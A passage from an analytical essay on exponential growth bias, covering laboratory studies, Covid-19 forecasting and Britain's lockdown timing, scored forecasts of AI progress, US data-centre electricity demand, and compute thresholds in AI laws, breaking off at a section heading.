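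Giving people more data points did not reduce their errors, but showing them the inverse of a growing series did. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) reports much smaller errors when the numbers fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of the participants who saw falling numerical series gave statistically correct answers. Land per person is an inverse statistic of this kind, since it falls as the number of people per square kilometre rises. Another is the cost of a given amount of AI computation, which falls by about a third each year.

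Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers increasingly cite it. Later experiments with other designs found errors in the same direction, so the evidence for the bias does not depend on that study. However, the size of the error it found is a poor guide to other settings.

The bias seems specific to curves. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots, and they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias.

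Experiments like these also assume that growth will continue, so a participant who expected pollution to level off would have counted as biased. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all exponential processes eventually reach a limit, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better.

### Loans and savings

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman applied the idea to household finance in 2009. They defined the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", as quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. Their data came from a 1983 US survey that asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on $1,000 of furniture bought in twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who repays $1,200 is paying about 35% a year, rather than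 the 20% the total suggests, because the debt shrinks every month.

Stango and Zinman measured each household's bias as the gap between the true rate and the stated one. More biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists accounted for many other characteristics. This correlation in survey data cannot prove that the bias caused the borrowing.

*Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) reports an experiment in which most participants made the same mistake with savings, expecting them to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to about $7,000 in 40 years, while adding the first year's interest 40 times gives only $3,000. For a quantity that grows 5× a year, straight-line reasoning predicts 9-fold growth after two years instead of 25-fold, which is a larger proportional error.

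### Teaching people during the pandemic

Covid-19 let researchers study how people judge compounding growth in a quantity many people were already following. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with American participants, run in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

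In the first study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%, and conservatives made larger errors than liberals. Because the growth had already happened, a reasonable expectation that the epidemic would slow cannot explain the error.

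The second study gave half of the participants a three-sentence warning that included the doubling time, and this partly corrected their guesses. In the third, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number for four dates in between, three days apart, and their final estimates were on average 173% higher than those of the other half.

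Support for social distancing also rose in both studies. Lammers and colleagues reported about a 2% probability in each that chance alone would produce differences that large, so the effect on attitudes is less certain than the effect on the estimates.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 124 German politics students in November 2020. The students learned that the United States had 25,000 cases on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number on 9 April without a calculator. The researchers told some of them to double the number every three days and gave them space to write the intermediate steps. These students' estimates were 142% higher than the others'. Because the researchers supplied the method, the result shows that people can follow it but not that they would think of it themselves.

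The gain in support was narrower this time. The exercise raised approval of limits on social contact but had no statistically significant effect on approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or part-time schooling. Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-analysed the American data and suspect that 10% to 15% of those participants answered carelessly. Random answers to such a question tend to be far too high, which inflates the averages.

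The correct answer to the students' question was five doublings, or 1.6 million cases. The United States recorded about 460,000 by 9 April because growth slowed, so a student who calculated correctly would have overestimated the number of recorded cases by a factor of 3.5. Working through intermediate steps teaches people what a growth rate implies, but not whether the rate will last.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

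Most charts of AI progress have a logarithmic axis. Newspapers charted Covid-19 on both logarithmic and linear axes, and researchers compared how well readers understood the two.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents the same chart of COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Asked which of two successive six-day periods had the larger increase in deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. Both groups were bad at predicting deaths a week ahead. Forecasts fell within a reasonable range 41% of the time in the linear group and 30% in the logarithmic group, which tended to predict too many deaths.

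Effects on policy views were inconsistent. People shown the linear chart wanted shops to stay closed for longer, but were less supportive of closing them. Both differences appeared only after Romano and colleagues adjusted for other answers, including how well people had understood the chart. A Canadian experiment, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found no effect on support for confinement.

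Other researchers had better results with the logarithmic scale. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers saw 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Those with a logarithmic chart underestimated less. Ryan and Evers (2021) found that people generally predicted too little growth on both scales. Some of their other results held when they measured absolute errors but disappeared when they measured squared errors, which give extreme answers more weight.

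In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the conflict to the task. They tested 95 students in Vilnius, about half studying languages and half computer science, using charts of cases in three countries.

| Task | Correct, linear chart | Correct, logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Read off the cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
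| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third will follow | 60% | 96% |

Students who were asked to predict a number for a future day guessed too low with the linear chart and too high with the logarithmic one. A short lesson reduced the errors on both scales. The computer scientists did no better than the linguists before the lesson, but they learned more from it.

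Based on these studies, a policymaker who looks at METR's logarithmic chart will probably see where the line is heading but may misjudge how much longer the tasks became in the past year. Showing both linear and logarithmic scales, with a few future values written out, would address the weaknesses of each scale, though none of the studies tested that combination.

### Scored forecasts of AI progress

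In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on existential risks and the technologies behind them. Participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical forecasting. In September 2025 the institute compared their short-term forecasts with events. According to *The 9.7 Percent*, a second-hand account from You On AI Field Guide, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI models later achieved on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%.

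If an event given a 10% chance happens, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. Four such events would suggest poor forecasting if they were independent, but these four probably shared a cause, since one burst of unexpected progress would raise scores on all four benchmarks. The tournament's results are therefore closer to one surprise than to four.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against AI progress in the 18 months up to October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from the institute's later project, a panel that regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd calculates that a reader would have done well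 to assume that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

In the forecasts he made for the panel in August 2025, Todd predicted faster progress than most. He still expected AI to score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and models reached 94% by September. Researchers' forecasts were least accurate on open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

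A third set of forecasts comes from a survey of 421 people at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares some of their median answers with forecasts from Todd, the superforecasters and the *AI 2027* scenario. Revenue figures are annualised.

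| Quantity and date | Forecast by | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Survey | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding), end of 2025 | Survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
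| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

All three revenue forecasts in the table were too low. Benchmark forecasts have a mixed record, and the survey's respondents were close on several. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

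Todd's review is biased toward finding underestimates. A forecast for the end of 2026 that AI has already beaten counts as an underestimate in October, but nobody can confirm an overestimate until the year ends. Todd says one personal forecast, $225 billion of revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. Todd also finds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

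### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions, and by August it had settled five. The one that came true was that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which favours bold ones, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Three of the misses concern effects on work, where adoption can lag years behind ability.

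*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is a better test because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its creators, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. At 65%, developments predicted to take twelve months would take about eighteen.

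The team's dates for the main event have moved much more than that:

- The original scenario had AI automating coding and then AI research during 2027.
- By January 2026, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), the authors expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.
- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the team's dates slightly again in August.
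- In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

The April revision shows how small changes in assumptions move such dates. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens any remaining wait by 27% if the doubling time stays constant. He also cut the task length he thought automated coding would require, from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at the four-month rate.

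Others doubt the latest date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration produce very different dates. A plan that worked only if the team's current estimate was right would have needed rewriting at least twice in 2026.

### Does exponential growth bias explain the record?

FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from a US think tank, attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness". Its example is the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. Their forecast was too low, but they had written down the equation for exponential growth and argued that a ceiling was near. They misjudged where the growth would stop, which is a different mistake from failing to see how fast it compounds.

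Revenue provides a more direct test. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, and their median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth. The starting figure was out of date, as revenue was really about $6.4 billion, and it grew 4.8-fold. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 1.9, of which the old starting figure contributed a factor of 1.36 and the low growth estimate another 1.40. Epoch AI found that many respondents had explained their answers by extending growth of 2× to 3× a year, so they were correctly multiplying but chose too small a factor. A one-year forecast is a weak test, though, because the bias has little effect over so short a period.

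Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. The first is a judgement about base rates. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a figure between the old and new trends. On Epoch AI's index, older models had gained 6 points a year and reasoning models gained 14. A forecaster who understood exponential growth but assumed 10 points a year would have been 6 points too low after eighteen months, equivalent to a factor of 2.3 in task length.

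The second reason is closer to the laboratory bias. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who treats the first rise as a gain of two points rather than a doubling will expect two more points next time. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts after that.

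Other errors came from doubts about benchmarks. Some respondents in the 2025 survey thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, which might suggest that their models were dangerous. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Todd overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new mathematics.

New methods probably best explain why the tournament's participants underestimated progress. They made their forecasts in 2022, two years before the first reasoning models, and even a perfect extrapolation of the trend they could see would have been too low.

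The same problem affects forecasts by specialists who compound carefully. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra extrapolated growth in effective compute to estimate when it would be enough for human-level AI, and her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the reasoning held up but the date now looks about twenty years too late. Human-level AI in that sense has no agreed arrival date yet, so this assessment compares her forecast with newer forecasts rather than with an outcome.

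Cheap experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask each forecaster for an annual growth factor and a level three years ahead. A forecaster who says 5× a year but predicts 20× growth over the three years has compounded incorrectly. One who says 2.7× a year and predicts 20× has done the arithmetic correctly and disagrees about the trend. Researchers could also ask half of the panel to write down intermediate values first, as in the Covid-19 studies. If this raised forecasts of AI revenue or task length as much as it raised forecasts of infections, exponential growth bias would be a large part of the problem.

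The choice of questions would also matter. Exponential growth bias should make people underestimate even quantities that have grown by a steady factor, such as training compute, while unforeseen methods should cause underestimates mainly where the pace has changed. Researchers would need to fix the list of questions in advance, include outcomes in the wider economy as well as benchmarks, and wait until every deadline has passed before scoring any answers.

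## Two case histories: the first Covid-19 wave and electricity for data centres

Misjudging a growth rate does damage by leading to bad decisions. In March 2020 the British government had to decide when to restrict daily life while Covid-19 infections doubled about every three days. Since about 2022, US electricity planners have had to decide what to build for data centres, after roughly fifteen years of nearly flat demand. British ministers lost days and weeks, whereas the American planners work on a timescale of years.

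### Britain in March 2020

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) told ministers how fast the epidemic was growing. Its estimate of the doubling time fell by more than a third within a week. The table lists the estimates alongside decisions in Britain and in Denmark, which acted earlier.

| Date | British advisers' estimate | British decision | Danish decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | More cases than expected | People with symptoms isolate | Non-essential public employees stay home; secondary schools and universities close |
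| 16 March | Cases doubling every 5 to 6 days | Voluntary distancing and household quarantine | Primary schools and day care close |
| 18 March | London's intensive care full in 15 days | School closures announced | Ban on public gatherings of more than 10 |
| 20 March | Intensive care cases doubling every 3 to 5 days | Pubs and restaurants close | |
| 23 March | Intensive care patients doubling every 3 to 4 days | National lockdown | |

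According to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), the modellers' data ran 5 to 7 days late, so the epidemic was further along than SAGE had believed. Three days later, *SAGE 16 minutes* (2020) estimated 5,000 to 10,000 new infections a day, with great uncertainty, and advised more social distancing as soon as possible.

The 18 March estimate came from a paper that the chief medical officer sent to the prime minister and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published. London had 800 intensive care beds, with just over 100 occupied, so demand could grow eightfold before the beds ran out. That is three doublings, or about 15 days if each takes five. The paper also warned that SAGE would need two to three weeks to judge the effect of the measures already in place. Ministers who waited for that evidence would have received it at about the time the beds ran out, or later. At the three- to four-day doubling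 time in *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), the beds would have lasted 9 to 12 days.

On 20 March, the government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, judged in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that London would very likely exceed its intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if ministers added measures that day. The hospitals had to find more beds, and they did so.

The advisers' early figures understated the growth rate, partly because they resembled estimates from China. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) found that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every 3 days before governments intervened, compared with the 5 to 7 days common in early papers. After Britain's first national measure, cases kept growing at the old rate for about nine days and rose roughly eightfold. The government was slow to announce that its estimate of the doubling time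 had changed. *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* (Peston, 2020) reported that a minister said on 27 March that cases were doubling every three to four days, compared with five in the government's first forecasts.

The lead-time factor, 2^(L/D), shows how much that revision mattered.

| Delay | Growth if cases double every 5.5 days | Growth if cases double every 3 days |
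|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.4-fold | 5-fold |
| 9 days | 3.1-fold | 8-fold |
| 14 days | 5.8-fold | 25-fold |
| 21 days | 14-fold | 128-fold |

The last two rows cover the two to three weeks that SPI-M-O expected to pass before any measure reduced intensive care admissions. They overstate what happened, because many people had begun to keep their distance before the lockdown.

### The cost of a week

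Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, modelled England's first wave using little more than daily growth factors. Confirmed cases grew about 21% a day at first and 6% a day once the voluntary measures took effect, then fell 4% a day under lockdown. When the model applied both sets of measures a week earlier, total cases by 1 June fell from about 158,000 to 41,000. That is a factor of 3.9, close to the one-week lead-time factor of 3.8 (seven days of 21% growth). The earlier measures also implied about 34,000 fewer deaths and a lockdown of 35 days instead of 69 to bring new cases down to the same level.

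Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, used a far more detailed model, with separate regions, age groups, hospitals and care homes. They estimated that locking down a week earlier could have cut deaths in England's first wave from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), and that waiting another week would have raised them to 132,800. The earlier lockdown reduces deaths by a factor of 1.9, half the factor in Arnold's model. Two other British models that Arnold and colleagues cite gave estimates of 28,000 and 30,000 lives saved.

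The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, relied on the estimate by Knock and colleagues. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), Hallett calls the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late" and concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Hallett also rejects the criticism that the governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, because by then they had no acceptable alternative.

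The Office for Statistics Regulation objected to how the inquiry presented the 23,000 figure. Its head, Humpherson (2026), wrote in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the inquiry's executive summary overstated the model's certainty by saying it had "established" the number. He had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the calculation moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown forward by a week. The figure is therefore an estimate for both, but the summary attributes it to the lockdown alone. The inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was too definitive but stood by the conclusion, which rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

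More fundamentally, researchers disagree about what turned the epidemic around. Knock and colleagues found that infections were still growing in every region just before lockdown. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2021) worked backwards from daily deaths and the usual time from infection to death, and found that fatal infections were probably already falling by then. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the Knock model and argued that such a detailed model makes many assumptions that are hard to check. If Wood is right, compulsion added less than the inquiry supposed and voluntary changes did more. Delay would still have been harmful, because voluntary measures that started a week earlier would also have begun when the epidemic was much smaller.

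### Denmark and the price of acting early

*Reported Changes in Dietary Habits During the COVID-19 Lockdown* lists the measures Denmark introduced from 13 to 18 March. They began ten days before the British lockdown but only three days before Britain's voluntary restrictions. Denmark began to reopen on 15 April, after 33 days, and Britain on 10 May, after 48. *Loneliness, worries, anxiety, and precautionary behaviours in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports 606 deaths in Denmark and 44,198 in the UK by early July, or roughly 10 and 66 per 100,000 people.

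Timing explains only part of that gap. *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19* (Mishra, Scott and colleagues, 2021) used two methods to estimate how the virus would have spread in Britain under Danish policy. The first gave Britain Denmark's reproduction number (the average number of people whom one infected person infects) on each day, which cut estimated British deaths to a third. The second reduced Britain's higher initial reproduction number by the same percentages as Denmark's, which made little difference. Mishra and colleagues consider the second method more plausible, and conclude that Britain suffered mainly because it had more infections when its measures began. Britain therefore needed to act earlier than Denmark to get the same result.

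Acting early means accepting definite harm to prevent harm that is still hard to see. India locked down with 434 known cases and South Africa with 927, neither with any recorded deaths. An unnecessary lockdown would have looked the same at the time. The UK inquiry found that none of the four governments had examined closely enough what a lockdown would do to children, vulnerable people and the economy, or had a plan for ending one. SAGE did not raise the health effects of economic damage until 23 March. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless autumn restrictions had also come earlier.

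Governments can act early without imposing more restriction overall. *The COVID-19 pandemic and the timing of government response* (Lindström, 2023) compared the Nordic countries and found that Finland and Norway imposed strict rules in March and relaxed them sooner. Sweden started slowly and loosened less, and its average strictness from mid-March to June was about the same as theirs.

### How forecasts of electricity demand changed

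Utilities forecast demand with statistical models of weather, population, economic output and appliance efficiency, fitted to past consumption. They then add large new customers one by one, based on connection requests and signed contracts. Past consumption is a good guide when thousands of small changes average out, but it contains almost no information about a new customer that may need as much power as a city.

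Official projections of data centres' electricity consumption have been both too high and too low. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that they had used 61 billion kilowatt-hours in 2006 and warned that consumption could pass 100 billion by 2011. Growth nearly stopped as companies moved work into large, efficient sites. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, projected 73 billion for 2020. Its next report, in 2024, found that consumption had already reached 76 billion in 2018 and 176 billion in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. It projected 325 to 580 billion for 2028.

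Forecasts of total demand moved even more. PJM Interconnection runs the largest US grid, across 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. Each January it forecasts how fast its summer peak will grow over the next ten years:

| Forecast published | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 2023 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 2024 | 1.7% | 18% |
| 2025 | 3.1% | 36% |
| 2026 | 3.6% | 42% |

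Within four years, the growth in electricity demand expected over a decade rose tenfold. PJM expected demand to grow by 32 gigawatts (GW) between 2024 and 2030, and attributed about 30 GW of that to data centres. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up utilities' filings nationwide. The five-year increase in peak demand forecast in those filings rose from 23 GW in 2022 to 39 GW in 2023, 128 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025.

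In 2022, planners who still predicted near-flat electricity demand were extending a trend that had held since about 2007. Forecasters who extended the pace of AI progress from before the first reasoning models made the same mistake.

### Build times

Between 2018 and 2023, electricity consumption by US data centres grew about 18% a year, doubling roughly every four years. That is slower than the growth in AI chips, but grids expand even more slowly. The table gives typical times for each kind of project and how much data-centre consumption would grow in that time at 18% a year.

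| Project | Time | Growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | 1.4-fold |
| New power plant, from connection request to operation | about 5 years | 2.3-fold |
| Connection of a large data centre in northern Virginia | up to 7 years | 3.2-fold |
| Long high-voltage line | about 10 years | 5.4-fold |

The five-year figure for power plants is Lawrence Berkeley's median for projects completed in 2023. Before a plant can connect, engineers study how its output would affect the surrounding grid and which upgrades its developer must pay for. Most applicants withdraw, and only 19% of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the world's densest cluster of data centres, gave the seven-year figure in 2024. Transmission lines take longest because they cross many properties and jurisdictions.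 The SunZia line from New Mexico to Arizona took 17 years to get from proposal to the start of construction.

A company that needs a data centre in two years can't wait for any of these, so many build beside an existing power plant or install their own generators. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* reports that federal regulators attribute the choice to build beside power plants to "significant delays" in PJM's ability to connect new plants and customers.

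### Requests that never become buildings

A developer who doesn't know which utility can connect a data centre soonest has good reason to apply to several, even though it will build only one. Each utility then counts the same data centre in its forecast. Other developers apply for power before they have land, money or a tenant, hoping to sell their place in the queue.

A rule change in Ohio came close to testing how much of the apparent demand from data centres was real. The utility AEP Ohio had about 30 GW of data-centre requests. In July 2025 state regulators approved a rule that made large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they asked for, for up to 12 years, whether or not they used it. Requests then fell by more than half, to about 13 GW, though some of the projects that withdrew may have been real ones that moved to another state.

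Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, found that data centres already connected to its grid drew about half the power they had requested. In 2025 it used such corrections to cut the utilities' forecast of peak demand in 2031 from 218 GW to 145 GW. The record peak at the time was about 85 GW, so even the corrected figure implied very fast growth. Grid Strategies judged that the national forecast was about 25 GW too high.

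US utilities have overbuilt on an exponential forecast before. Electricity consumption grew about 7% a year until 1973, doubling every decade, and companies ordered power plants expecting that growth to continue. After the oil shock, growth fell to less than half that rate. Utilities cancelled around 100 nuclear reactors, and in 1983 a public agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors it never finished.

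Building too little is also expensive. In December 2025, PJM's auction for future generating capacity cleared at the highest price the rules allowed and fell 6.6 GW short of its reliability target.

### Who pays, and the rules of 2026

A utility normally recovers the cost of new lines and plants from all its customers over several decades. If a data centre closes after eight years or never opens, households and other businesses pay the rest. They can also pay more before any data centre closes or is cancelled. The cost of PJM's capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $14.7 billion for 2025–26, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of it to data centres, including some not yet built.

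The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to customers. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write new rules for data centres beside power plants. According to Mondaq, these data centres must all pay for services that keep the grid stable, even when they draw no power from it. They can reserve and pay for a fixed amount of grid power, take power only when the grid has some to spare, or use spare power temporarily until the grid upgrades they need are complete. POWER magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) reports that PJM's proposals under the order made the power plants involved pay for all necessary upgrades.

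National rules have taken longer. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider rules for connecting any customer above 20 megawatts. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments and in April 2026 promised to act by the end of June. Meanwhile it approved a faster connection process in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central states, according to T&D World's *FERC Targets June 2026 Action on Large Load Interconnection Proceeding* (2026). On 18 June, FERC told each grid operator under its authority to show that its rules could handle large customers or propose new ones, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

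That was less than the Trump administration had wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). One commissioner warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). In October, almost a year after Wright's request, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large customers that had not brought matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

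### What differed between the two cases

British officials counted only a fraction of infections, but the count was still good enough to estimate the doubling time because, as Pellis and colleagues point out, missing a constant share of cases leaves the growth rate unchanged. Electricity planners meter present consumption almost perfectly, but they plan from requests, and the share of requests that turn into buildings changes with the rules and with developers' hopes. Growth in the queue of requests may therefore be a poor guide to growth in demand.

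British ministers could lock down the country within a day of deciding to. No single body can do the equivalent for electricity, because utilities, state commissions, grid operators, FERC and the data-centre companies each control part of the system.

Governments could lift lockdowns within weeks, though they could not undo the deaths or the lost schooling. Customers pay for a transmission line for decades, whether or not they need it. Temporary and interruptible service is the closest electricity planners have come to a reversible measure. It lets a data centre start operating before the grid upgrades are finished, and reduces the loss if the expected demand never arrives.

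Policy and private caution together ended Covid's first wave, though researchers still dispute how much each contributed. Rising prices and a slowing economy ended the electricity boom of the 1960s. Data-centre demand is still growing, but if investors lose confidence in AI, that growth could slow faster than any regulator could make it.

The cases also differ in the ratio of lead time to doubling time. In an epidemic doubling every three days, a measure that took three weeks to relieve hospitals had a lead time of seven doublings. A power line that takes ten years to build has a lead time of only about two and a half doublings at the recent growth rate of data-centre consumption. A law on training compute that needed three years to take effect would have a lead time of about seven doublings, the same as the hospital measure.

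## Compute thresholds and fixed dates in AI law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began 52 months later, in August 2025. At 5× a year, frontier training compute would have grown about a thousandfold in that time. The largest known training runs, from GPT-3 to Grok 4, are consistent with that estimate.

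The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after the release of ChatGPT and agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The threshold took effect 20 months later. If the trend held, frontier training compute grew 14-fold in that time.

### What each threshold triggers

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

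A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Its criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

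Three states have since put the 10^26 threshold into their own laws, starting with California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

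New York and Illinois use the same two tests. New York's RAISE Act, as amended (New York State Senate, 2026), requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

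| Law | Threshold | Test for heavier duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none | from August 2025 |
| US executive order | 10^26 FLOP | none | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | revenue above $500 million | from January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | revenue above $500 million | from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | revenue above $500 million | from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

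### How long a tenfold gap lasts

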